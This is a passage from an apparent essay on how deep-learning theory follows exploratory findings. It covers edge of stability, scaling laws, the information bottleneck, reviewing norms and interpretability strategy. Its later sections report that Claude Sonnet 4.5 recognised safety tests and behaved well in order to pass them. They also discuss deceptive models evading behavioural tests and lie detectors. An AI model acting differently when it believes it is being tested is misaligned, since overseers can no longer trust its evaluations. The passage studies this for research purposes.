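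### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can overshoot. Suppose the error near its minimum is ½Sx², where x is one parameter's distance from its best value and S is the curvature. The gradient is then Sx, so one training step gives

x(new) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

For a positive curvature S, the distance shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which means that S must be below 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the parameter crosses the minimum but lands slightly closer to it, and after 50 steps the distance is about 0.5% of its original size. At a curvature of 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown about 117-fold.

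The curvature of a network's error depends on the direction in which its parameters change. The network's sharpness is the largest of these curvatures (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Classical theory guarantees that the error falls at every step if the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but gives no reason to expect training to work above that.

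In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks. They calculated each gradient from the whole training set, which almost nobody does in practice because small random batches take much less computation. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 small photographs with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the calculation predicts. About 215 steps later, the error jumped.

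According to the calculation, the swings should have kept growing until training failed. Instead, the sharpness stopped rising and hovered around 200, and the error fell over the long run despite many short rises. Cohen and his colleagues saw the same pattern with other designs, tasks and step sizes. They called the rise in sharpness "progressive sharpening" and the hovering "the edge of stability".

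They also cut the step size partway through training, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300. They then tried momentum, a variant in which each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one. For a common version, the calculation gives a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η, or 380 for a step size η of 0.01 and β = 0.9. In each setting they tried, the sharpness levelled off at the momentum threshold for that setting.

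This was exploration, but it relied on old theory. Somebody who had plotted the sharpness without knowing the formula would have seen a plateau at 200 without knowing why. Others had come close to finding the pattern. Cohen and colleagues point to a table from 2018 and a graph from 2020 in which related quantities sit near 2/η, and they say that Stanisław Jastrzębski and his colleagues had more or less conjectured the whole pattern in 2020. But Jastrzębski's group worked with random batches, where the pattern is much messier. It became clear only in an experiment that left out the random batches, which made the training unrealistic.

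About eighteen months later, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) offered an explanation of the hovering in *Self-Stabilization*. They noticed that the quadratic calculation treats the curvature as fixed, while in a network it changes from place to place. The effect is like a ball bouncing between the walls of a valley that get steeper towards one end. Bouncing a distance x from the valley floor adds about ½Sx² to the error, where S is the curvature, so the same bounce adds more error where the walls are steeper. Gradient descent therefore also pushes the ball towards the flatter end, and the push grows with x².

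If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, their simplified equations are

x(new) = −(1 + ηy)x

y(new) = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β (no relation to the momentum setting) measures how quickly the sharpness changes from place to place. To take some invented values, let η be 0.01, α be 100 and β be 20,000. The sharpness then changes by 1 − 100x² at each step. While the swings are tiny, it rises by about 1 per step. Once it passes the threshold, the swings grow, and when they exceed 0.1 the sharpness begins to fall. It drops below the threshold, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again. With a change of variables, these become the equations biologists use for predators and prey, with the swings as the foxes and the sharpness as the rabbits.

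Damian and colleagues checked their predictions by repeating the 2021 experiments. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function that behaves this way and proved why training on it ends with the sharpness just below the threshold.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) went further in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* by averaging out the swings. They derived an equation for the smoothed path of the parameters and found that it accurately predicted long stretches of training in practical types of network. The jagged error curve is a smoothly falling curve plus a contribution from the swings. Their derivation was informal, so the support for the equation comes from its match with experiment. Jeremy Cohen had led the 2021 experiments and Alex Damian had led the 2022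 theory, so the observation and the theory weren't the work of separate camps.

This explains why training can continue at the threshold, but not why the sharpness rises towards it. The 2022 theory assumes that α is positive, which amounts to assuming progressive sharpening. In 2021, Cohen and his colleagues wrote that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, and the 2024 paper still calls it theoretically unexplained.

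The gap remained in 2026. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) objects that earlier theories describe what happens near the threshold but don't explain why training gets there from an arbitrary starting point, and it proposes a quantity called the edge coupling to explain this. Five months later, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) still criticizes the best-known earlier work for assuming progressive sharpening without giving a mechanism.

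*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a proof of sharpening for simplified networks with two linear layers, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a tiny classifier that includes the function σ. The second proof requires a step size of at least 0.9 and starting weights in a narrow range, so it shows a clear reason why sharpening can happen, but not that this reason applies to ordinary networks. According to Simon and colleagues, there is still no quantitative explanation suitable for realistic networks.

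Researchers are still extending the account to training with random batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) argues that random batches require different measures of stability. Others have used the original pattern to ask new questions. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), for instance, studies whole-dataset training and argues that the limit on sharpness affects the learning of some examples more than others.

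This is probably the best case in deep learning for exploring first. A puzzling plot led within four years to a theory that makes accurate numerical predictions. But the pattern was a single number, and researchers already knew a formula for it, which are advantages most exploratory findings lack.

### Scaling laws

A language model's error on new text falls smoothly as parameters, data or computing power increase. Joel Hestness and his colleagues reported such regularities for several kinds of task in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI measured them for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When data and computing power were plentiful, the error was roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%.

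This was useful to anyone about to spend a lot of money on a model. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model has to train on less text. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.73. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to answer the same question and found an exponent of about 0.5.

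The two fits lead to very different recommendations. For 100 times the computing power, the 2020 fit implies using about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text, while the 2022 fit implies using 10 times as much of each. For 10,000 times the computing power, the recommended model is about 830 times as large under the 2020 fit and 100 times as large under the 2022 fit.

Hoffmann's team tested their advice directly. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the tests they tried.

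Their fit also shows where the exponent comes from. They modelled the error as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where E is the error that no model can avoid. If we substitute D = C/6N for a computing budget C and find the N that makes L smallest, N turns out to be proportional to C^(b/(a + b)). If a and b are equal, the power is exactly 0.5. It would be 0.73 only if the benefit of more text grew nearly three times as fast, in exponent, as the benefit of more parameters. The answer is thus a ratio of two fitted numbers, and modest errors in measuring either of them lead to very different models at large scale.

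Hoffmann's team blamed the disagreement on how the step size changes during training. It normally shrinks towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run and read off the error partway through, which would have inflated the error measured for short runs. In 2024, Tomer Porian and his colleagues reproduced the 2020 exponent and found that the schedule wasn't the main cause. The difference went away when they counted the computation in the model's last layer, shortened a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and tuned the training settings to each model's size.

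In the same year, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the gap to Kaplan's decision to leave token embeddings out of the parameter count. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best model for a small budget has 3 million parameters, 2 million of them embeddings. With 100 times the computation, the best model has 30 million parameters, 6 million of them embeddings, and trains on ten times as much text. Counting all parameters, model size grows tenfold, which is computation to the power of 0.5. Without the embeddings, model size grows 24-fold and computation appears to grow 240-fold, which gives a power of 0.58. The distortion shrinks as models get larger.

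The 2020 exponent was thus partly an artefact in the sense used for saliency maps, since it depended on how the team counted. It fitted their own data well, but nobody had a theory of how far the curve could be trusted outside the range they had measured, and it misled people where they most wanted to use it. Other experimenters, rather than theorists, corrected it by measuring more carefully. With the counting fixed, the method works very well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final error of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

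There are several possible explanations for why the error follows a power law at all. One, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, is geometric. If the data vary in only d dimensions, a model with N parameters can divide that space into about N cells, each with sides proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model fits a linear function in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the side length and its squared error to the fourth power, which gives N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then mean that text has about 53 dimensions.

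Eric Michaud and his colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills, starting with the most commonly needed. They assumed that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−α). This is also a power law, but it follows from the one they assumed for skill frequencies, so the explanation leaves open why the data has that distribution.

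Both ideas are consistent with a straight line on a logarithmic graph, as are others, so we can't tell from the curve's shape which is right. To test them, a theorist would have to predict the exponent from something measured independently. Simon and colleagues add another candidate explanation, the way models pack many features into few units, and see some recent progress towards such predictions, though none is reliable yet. The most influential regularity in the field still has no accepted explanation six years after Kaplan's paper.

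### The information bottleneck

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby started from a theory. Tishby had helped to develop the information bottleneck in the 1990s as a general account of what a good summary is. Let X be an input, Y its correct label, and T a layer's activations. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits that the activations reveal about the input, and I(T;Y) is the number they reveal about the label. A good summary reveals a lot about the label and little else, so it makes

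I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

as small as possible, where β sets how much the label matters.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with twelve yes-or-no inputs and estimated throughout training how much information each layer held about the input and about the label. Both amounts rose at first. Then, in a much longer phase, the information about the label stayed high while the information about the input fell. They called this compression and argued that it is why networks do well on new data. They attributed it to the noise that comes from training on small random batches.

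This was an articulated theory by the standards discussed earlier. It implied that a network that never compressed should generalise badly, and that removing the noise should stop the compression.

Within about a year, Andrew Saxe and six colleagues had checked both claims. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, for the function σ. Saxe's team also saw compression with tanh, but it mostly disappeared when they used the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, or no function, and the networks could still generalise well. Tanh networks also compressed when the team trained them on the whole dataset at once, without any batch noise.

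A single unit illustrates what happened. Suppose the unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs are about −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. To estimate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted outputs into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. These four outputs fall into different bins, so the bin identifies the input, and the information is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 5, the outputs are all within 0.0001 of −1 or 1. They then fall into only two bins, and the information drops to 1 bit.

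With the function that sets negative numbers to zero in place of tanh, growing weights change the outputs from 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 0, 5 and 10, but the information stays at 1.5 bits. On this account, the compression came from weights growing until tanh flattened out. Even with tanh, no information was lost, because the four outputs were still different numbers, though the bins were too coarse to separate them.

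During the public review of Saxe's paper, Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that its estimates of information were poor and that other networks do compress when information is estimated properly. Other researchers soon lent them some support, reporting compression in networks without tanh by using estimators that adapt to the range of the activations. But one of these groups, led by Ivan Chelombiev, also found that the amount of compression varied between training runs and didn't reliably indicate how well a network generalised.

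In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and his colleagues found a problem that affected both sides. If a network's activations can take any value and nothing random happens inside it, the true mutual information between input and activations is usually either infinite or constant, so it can't fall during training. The estimates instead track how tightly the activations cluster, which is a real phenomenon. This clustering resembles neural collapse, which other researchers described in 2020 without relying on information theory.

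So the theory was less articulated than it looked. The formula was exact, but it didn't specify how to measure information in an ordinary network. People who measured it differently got different results, so the theory's defenders could reject the counter-experiments. Still, the theory was easier to test than the vague explanation of batch normalisation, because critics knew which networks to train. Little evidence now supports the strong claim that compression in a distinct second phase produces generalisation in all networks, but weaker versions survive. Kenji Kawaguchi and his colleagues proved in 2023 that certain measures of information limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, and Simon and colleagues still count the information-theoretic approach among the existing perspectives on deep learning.

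### Comparing the three

| | Edge of stability | Scaling laws | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | A measured plateau near a known threshold (2021, with hints from 2018) | Fitted curves (2017 and 2020) | A general theory (1990s, applied to deep networks by 2017) |
| What researchers explained later | Why training survives at the threshold, and the smoothed path it takes | Why the 2020 and 2022 fits disagree | Why compression appears in some measurements and not in others |
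| How long it took | About a year and a half for the mechanism, three and a half for the path | Two years from the second fit | One to two years |
| What was still open in 2026 | Why sharpness rises in realistic networks | Why the error follows a power law, and what sets the exponent | Whether any weaker version explains generalisation |

Whether somebody could isolate a cause seems to matter more than the order of events. Cohen's team removed the random batches, Porian's changed one training choice at a time, and Saxe's swapped a single function. These experiments all needed a definite idea of what to change, but not a finished theory. Nobody has yet found an equally clean experiment for the power law itself, perhaps because it is hard to change the number of dimensions in real text while keeping everything else the same.

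### Naturalists before Darwin

Some people doubt that collecting patterns is a good way to reach a theory. In TsviBT's *koan divining alien datastructures from ram activations* (2024), two speakers discuss how to understand an alien computer when they can only watch its memory. Suppose it uses a hash table, which calculates where to store each item from the item itself. The memory would look disordered to an investigator who has never heard of hash tables, because different data, or even restarting the same program, can change where everything is stored. An expert might recognise the hash table, but a beginner who kept only the ideas that improved the next prediction would probably throw away the early, clumsy versions of the right idea.

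A dialogue that is mainly about understanding minds also offers an alien computer as an allegory for mechanistic interpretability. One speaker suggests writing useful programs instead of examining the machine, because anyone who writes enough of them will eventually need something like a hash table, invent it, and then be able to recognise one in the alien computer. The same speaker accepts that Michael Faraday learned a great deal from experiments, but thinks he was handling magnets and currents directly, so the phenomenon was much less scrambled than in the computer. General relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but studying the orbit would have been a poor way to arrive at the theory.

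In the forum discussion that followed, a reader objected that naturalists before Darwin had no good theory of why living things are as they are, but did have concepts such as species, life cycles and reproduction. These concepts reduced an enormous number of observations to a much shorter list of things to explain, and Darwin would have had a far harder time without them. The reader agreed that evolution easily explains finches' beaks but is very hard to infer from them, and that a fact may be useless at one stage and valuable later. The oddity in Mercury's orbit wouldn't have helped Einstein much in 1907, when he was starting on general relativity, but it was probably of some help once he had a draft to check.

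TsviBT answered that data can help, but that inventing new ideas is separate work, and that researchers tend to choose whatever is easy to see. This criticizes a preference for neat observations with the same image of searching under the street light that LeCun had used against people who preferred methods with proofs. TsviBT wanted researchers who spend at most 2% of their effort questioning basic assumptions to spend 50% or 80% on it. The two eventually agreed that ready-made patterns are useful ingredients for a theory, but that collecting them can distract people from building one. They still disagreed about how much effort researchers should shift to questioning assumptions.

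The history of Darwin's finches supports both sides in part. According to UCR Palm Desert's *The intellectual descendants of Wallace and Darwin* (2024), Darwin labelled most of his birds only as coming from the Galápagos, because he had no reason to think that birds would differ between neighbouring islands with similar climates. The ornithologist John Gould discovered that they did by comparing Darwin's specimens with those of the captain and other crew members, who had recorded the islands. Darwin's assumptions had led him to leave out the most important fact about his collection. On the other hand, Gould recognised the species because earlier naturalists had worked out how to classify birds, and the crew's labels were useful even though nobody wrote them with a theory in mind.

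Edge's *In The Beginning Is The Theory* argues for theory and cites Darwin, who held that an observation is useful only if the observer has some view in mind. Karl Popper used to make this point by telling an audience to observe and waiting for someone to ask what they should observe. As discussed earlier, philosophers of exploratory experimentation mostly accept the point, and Cohen's team had a question in mind. In 1863 Darwin advised a young scientist to let theory guide his observations but to put very little of it in his papers.

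The reader's claim about raw materials seems right in Darwin's case. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* says that the evidence in *On the Origin of Species* wasn't original, and that Darwin's achievement was to explain known facts in a new way. If so, his theory depended on facts that were already available. But many naturalists knew those facts, and for a long time none of them produced the theory, so the facts alone weren't enough.

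The machine-learning cases divide in a similar way. Mathematicians had worked out the idea of a stability threshold for other purposes, without studying training curves, much as TsviBT recommends. But the mathematics had not led anyone to expect that networks would settle at the threshold and keep learning. The information bottleneck was also a borrowed idea, and although it was deep, it fit badly. Scaling laws may be like the measurements of Mercury's orbit before general relativity, which were precise enough to test a new theory but didn't show theorists how to find one.

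Neural networks are better suited to exploration than Darwin's birds in one respect. A researcher who forgets to record something important can usually train the network again and record it, whereas Darwin couldn't easily go back to the Galápagos.

### How far three cases go

The edge of stability shows that an exploratory finding about networks can lead to a quantitative theory. Scaling laws show that a regularity can be worth a great deal of money before anyone understands it. The information bottleneck shows that starting from an elegant general theory does not guarantee ending with a correct one.

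These three examples don't show how often exploration leads to theory. All three are famous, and findings usually become famous because something came of them. If researchers reported 200 curious patterns in 2021 and theorists went on to explain four, a historian looking for good examples a few years later would find those four and might conclude that exploration nearly always leads to theory. Lists of physical laws that scientists measured first and explained afterwards, such as Boyle's and Ohm's, have the same weakness. Simon and colleagues, who give such a list, also warn that most large-scale statistics of networks don't follow any simple law, or at least don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

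How long an explanation took also depends on where we start counting and what we include. The edge of stability took a year and a half to explain if we count from the 2021 paper, four years if we count from the first hints, and is still unexplained if we include the rise in sharpness. We also don't know whether the explanation would have come without the 2021 plots. Nobody who hadn't seen them found self-stabilisation, but a theorist might have done so by expanding the error to one more term.

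Applying these cases to interpretability is also risky. Any two laboratories can define sharpness, error and model size in the same way, though they sometimes count different parameters. Researchers who look for features don't yet agree on what a feature is. They are more like the naturalists who worked before there was a settled way to classify birds, and these cases provide little evidence about how long such a stage lasts.

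A better study would choose its cases before anyone knew how they turned out. Someone could list every new regularity and every new general theory reported at one large conference, then check five years later which had been explained, refuted, used or forgotten. Papers from 2021 are already old enough for this.

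## What it costs to wait for a theory

Nobody knows how long a theory of trained networks will take, and one may never come. Meanwhile, researchers have papers to publish and companies have to decide which models to release. They will sometimes act on wrong explanations if they accept partial ones, but they lose whatever they could have learned from those if they refuse every explanation that lacks a theory. Nobody has measured either harm well, but there is some evidence about both.

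### What reviewers ask for

When Thomas Dietterich edited the journal *Machine Learning*, he worried that researchers would stop exploring. In *Exploratory Research in Machine Learning* (1990), he divided research into six phases: exploring a new problem, inventing methods for it, testing each method, comparing the methods, analysing them mathematically, and connecting everything in a theory. Nearly all the manuscripts that reached the journal contained tests, comparisons or mathematical analysis. Dietterich was glad that the field had matured this far, but he feared it would decline into "algorithm polishing", meaning modest improvements to familiar methods.

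By exploration he meant finding tasks that no existing method could perform, which is narrower than looking for patterns in trained networks. He expected an exploratory paper to state the new problem precisely, long before researchers had a theory to answer it. The paper also had to show that the problem was new, discuss whether anyone could solve it, describe the issues that mattered and propose an agenda. Readers had to be able to tell whether a problem from another subject was of the same kind. Yet the three papers he recommended as models relied on examples worked by hand or on half-built programs, without the systematic tests he expected in later phases.

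More than thirty years later, Nakkiran and Belkin, both known for their work on double descent, made a similar complaint in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* (2022). They thought the main conferences gave too little support to experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. They pointed out that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for such work, and that their calls for papers didn't mention research into how existing systems behave. They also cited the many separate workshops that researchers had organised for it.

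Nakkiran and Belkin had weaker evidence about reviewers. They wrote that reviewers often ask for better results on an application, and that reviewers ask for "theoretical justification" even when a paper is purely experimental. They called this folklore and cited a talk and an earlier paper, but gave no count of such reviews.

Later studies of peer review give them some indirect support. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) and *ActReview* (2026) both include weak or missing theoretical justification among their categories of reviewer complaints. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) states, in a checklist for imitating human reviewers, that they frequently treat missing theory as a major weakness in papers that propose algorithms. The categories show that reviewers make this complaint, but not how often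 it leads to the rejection of a paper that only set out to report an experiment.

Lenient reviewing also has drawbacks. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* says that the literature moves fast but accepts flawed papers as a result. Herrmann and colleagues, who fully agree with Nakkiran and Belkin's complaint, give examples of claims that later did not hold up. In one 2018 study, an older, standard type of language network outperformed newer designs once researchers tuned it properly. If reviewers insist on improvements, researchers will report them, and some of the reported improvements won't be real.

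Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if the work had been worse. For example, one paper might present a simple idea that improves performance and two that failed. Another might combine all three, get the same improvement and never test them separately. A hurried reviewer may prefer the second because it looks more sophisticated, although the first is more informative. Rewarding the first would raise standards without requiring any theory.

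Nakkiran and Belkin propose similar rules for reviewers. A reviewer who wants more experiments should name the claim that lacks support and the experiment that would supply it. Their ideal for a quantitative conjecture is a "theorem without a proof", a statement exact enough that somebody could try to prove it. They want researchers to articulate explanations as fully as possible, but they don't want reviewers to demand proofs. They also accept that full precision is often impossible. Nobody can define "natural images" well enough to state a theorem about them, but researchers can still study them, as biologists study life without an exact definition of it.

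They are less convincing about surprise. They count an experiment as surprising if a reasonable share of experts, closer to 20% than to 99%, would predict the wrong result, and they ask reviewers to be generous because publishing an unsurprising experiment does little harm. That may be true, but publishing a surprising result that is wrong is the greater danger. A result that most experts think unlikely is more likely to be wrong, so reviewers who are generous about surprise should be strict about the checks.

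### The rules in 2026

The conferences' written rules are now fairly favourable to experimental work. ICLR tells its reviewers that a lack of record-breaking results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper, and that new empirical knowledge counts as a contribution. Its example of a good negative review criticises an algorithm for not being justified "either by theory or practice", so justification by practice would have been enough. ICML accepts either theory or experiments as support for a claim and calls a better understanding of existing methods "equally valuable". NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods, which addresses one of Nakkiran and Belkin's complaints.

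In 2026, NeurIPS also began asking researchers to choose one of five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. None of them is experimental science. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, but gives no matching instruction about experimental papers that lack theory. When NeurIPS (2026) announced the types, it gave the original lottery ticket paper as an example of a general contribution, alongside a paper that introduced a model for dividing images into objects. Reviewers would judge a paper that tries to understand networks by the same guidelines as one that offers a new tool.

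NeurIPS's rules for negative results are stricter than Nakkiran and Belkin would like. They think a well-designed experiment with a surprising result deserves publication even without an explanation. NeurIPS requires deeper analysis than an observation that an experiment turned out unexpectedly, but careful experiments guided by conjectures can supply it, and a proof isn't necessary. Its example is a 2016 paper that used experiments and some theory to argue that two textbook explanations of why models do well on new data can't account for neural networks. The paper didn't establish a replacement for them.

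Reviewers may ignore all of this. Herrmann and colleagues doubted that new outlets would be enough to change attitudes, and they noticed that one of these outlets, the journal TMLR, described itself as open to topics that mainstream venues might not accept yet. Someone could now check what reviewers do, because ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected papers whose authors agree. But the rejected papers matter most here, and the authors who agree may not be typical.

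### Models that lead for seven weeks

Peer review at NeurIPS and ICML also takes longer than the best language model usually keeps its lead. Researchers had to submit full papers to NeurIPS by 6 May 2026 and heard the decision on 24 September, twenty weeks later. For ICML, the wait was thirteen weeks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

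An explanation loses its value more slowly than these figures suggest. Some new leaders may be hardly better than the models they replace. Epoch scored GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) at 154.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 155.6, but the uncertainty ranges are 9 to 11 points wide and overlap almost completely. People also keep using models that no longer lead. The wildlife team might run its classifier for five years, and an explanation of the night failures would be useful throughout that time.

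For someone who does follow the leading model, a lot depends on whether an explanation survives a change of model. If it survives each change with probability r, the average number of models it applies to is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

An explanation with r = 0.5 applies to two models on average, and one with r = 0.9 applies to ten. At about seven weeks per model, they last about 14 and 70 weeks. If researchers start when a model takes the lead and need 20 weeks to explain it, an explanation with r = 0.5 will usually be out of date before they finish.

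An explanation that names particular units or directions applies to only one set of weights, so researchers have to find it again in every new model. Explanations based on training should last as long as engineers keep training in the same way. The edge-of-stability threshold, for example, depends on the training method and step size, regardless of who trains the model. A regularity may also last without an explanation, as scaling laws have.

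Research tools also become outdated. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published in late 2025, reports that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters. That behaviour often involves large models that carry out long tasks in complicated environments and write long chains of reasoning.

Because models are replaced quickly, a general theory that outlasts them would be more valuable, but many models would come and go unexplained while researchers waited for it. The rapid turnover also helps researchers test explanations. Each new model is a test case that nobody could have used to form an earlier explanation, so an explanation that correctly predicts how the next three models behave has passed a much harder test than one that only fits the first.

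### The argument from urgency

Waiting for a theory would do much more harm if models became dangerous before anyone understood them, as *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) argues. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Given the trajectory at the time, he would have bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

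By his estimates, understanding could come several years too late. He wanted more people to work on interpretability and wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported controls on exports of computer chips to China, so that democratic countries could use part of their lead to wait for interpretability to mature. He thought a lead of one or two years might determine whether it matured in time. Taken literally, his dates leave a gap of at least three years, so such a lead would be enough only if the research also sped up.

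Amodei says that every advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose a model, and he doesn't ask anyone to wait for a complete theory. He describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But he also admits that much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he believed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most 3% of them.

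Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has become much less hopeful about fully understanding models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. His team gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders still make large errors when they reconstruct a model's activations, and these errors show no sign of going away. Models compensate when researchers remove a part. The newest systems also do much of their work over many steps with outside tools, which leaves more to explain. The team can't rule out that more time and money would solve these problems.

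Amodei argues that companies can't rely only on testing how models behave, because a deceptive model would try to pass the tests. He says questioning it is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. This seems right, but urgency is only a reason to work faster and to use partial explanations, and it doesn't make any particular explanation more likely to be true.

### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

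The Google DeepMind team responded to the same pressure by changing its goals. Nanda described the change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a move from reverse-engineering whole networks to work that researchers can validate on today's models. The team chooses a long-term aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a "proxy task", a measurable task on a current model that should indicate progress towards that aim, and tries the simplest methods first.

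Their main example comes from Anthropic's usual safety tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction from the activations during the safety tests, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

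Nanda's team concludes that a partial understanding was enough to repair a broken test. The case also supports Amodei's doubts about relying on behaviour alone. However, subtracting a direction could make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests, so some of the 8% could be an artefact. The team says a core difficulty is verifying that a change isn't just a side effect. Subtracting random directions of the same size would be an obvious comparison.

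The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is better evidence for its approach. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. It improved these scores without learning what they meant. It then predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this prediction mostly failed. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, though they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team learned far more from these tasks than from the reconstruction scores, and gave autoencoders a lower priority.

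It still allows exploration, preferably where interesting findings are likely, but usually for no more than two weeks. After that, researchers should find a task to validate what they have learned or move on. Two weeks may be enough for an experienced team with a fast computer. But Du Fay needed a year of experiments to find two kinds of electricity, and if Olah and Jermyn are right that good measurements develop from observation, a field without settled concepts may often need longer to know what to measure.

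The team counts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if it tests an understanding that serves the larger goal, so the proposal is broader than it sounds. Nanda's modular-addition formula yielded such predictions, although there was no practical need for a network that adds numbers. Read this way, the proposal adds little to Boge and Mosig's request that researchers make explanations testable. The more controversial demand is that researchers should justify even ambitious reverse-engineering with practical results.

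The team also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that checks whether a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss every model that lies without writing those words. Researchers can look for such weaknesses by testing their methods on different data, but a method may pass every available test and still fail later, when conditions change.

### A remedy that stopped working

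Scurvy is Boge and Mosig's example of such a failure. Lemons passed a very good practical test in Lind's trial, and the navy began issuing them in the 1790s. But the remedy became unreliable when people boiled the juice or replaced the lemons with limes, and chemists didn't identify vitamin C until 1933.

Boiling the juice was a sensible attempt to preserve it. A mistaken explanation of the remedy could have been worse than none. A naval doctor who believed that lemons cure scurvy because they are sour would have confidently approved both boiling the juice and switching to limes, since boiled juice and limes are sour too. A doctor with no explanation might have been more careful.

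This is a strong reason to want an explanation but a weak reason to wait for one. If the navy had refused to use lemons until chemists understood why they worked, sailors would have gone without them for more than 130 years. Repeating Lind's trial using boiled juice would also have revealed the problem, without any chemistry. But suppliers change many things, including the barrels, the season and the orchard, and nobody can run a trial for each one. Someone who knows about vitamin C can tell which changes are worth checking and measure the vitamin in the juice before the ship sails.

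Replacing one AI model with another is a change of this kind. The direction that Lindsey's team subtracted was useful in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so little is known about why that nobody can be confident the same method will work on a later model. Engineers can repeat the experiment much faster than the navy could, but a later model might also detect the new test, a problem the navy did not have when testing lemons.

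### Twelve quarters of decisions

An invented example can make the trade-off clearer. A company makes one important decision about its models every quarter for three years, or twelve in all. Without any explanation, it gets 50% of them right. A good theory would raise that to 90%, but will be available only after eight quarters. If the company waits, it can expect

8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 7.6

right decisions. Suppose it uses a partial explanation in the meantime, and that this gives the right decision with probability p. If the theory still arrives on time, the total is

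8p + 4 × 0.9 = 8p + 3.6

This is more than 7.6 whenever p is above 0.5. But the people who develop the partial explanation might have been working on the theory. If that delays the theory by two quarters, the total becomes

10p + 2 × 0.9 = 10p + 1.8
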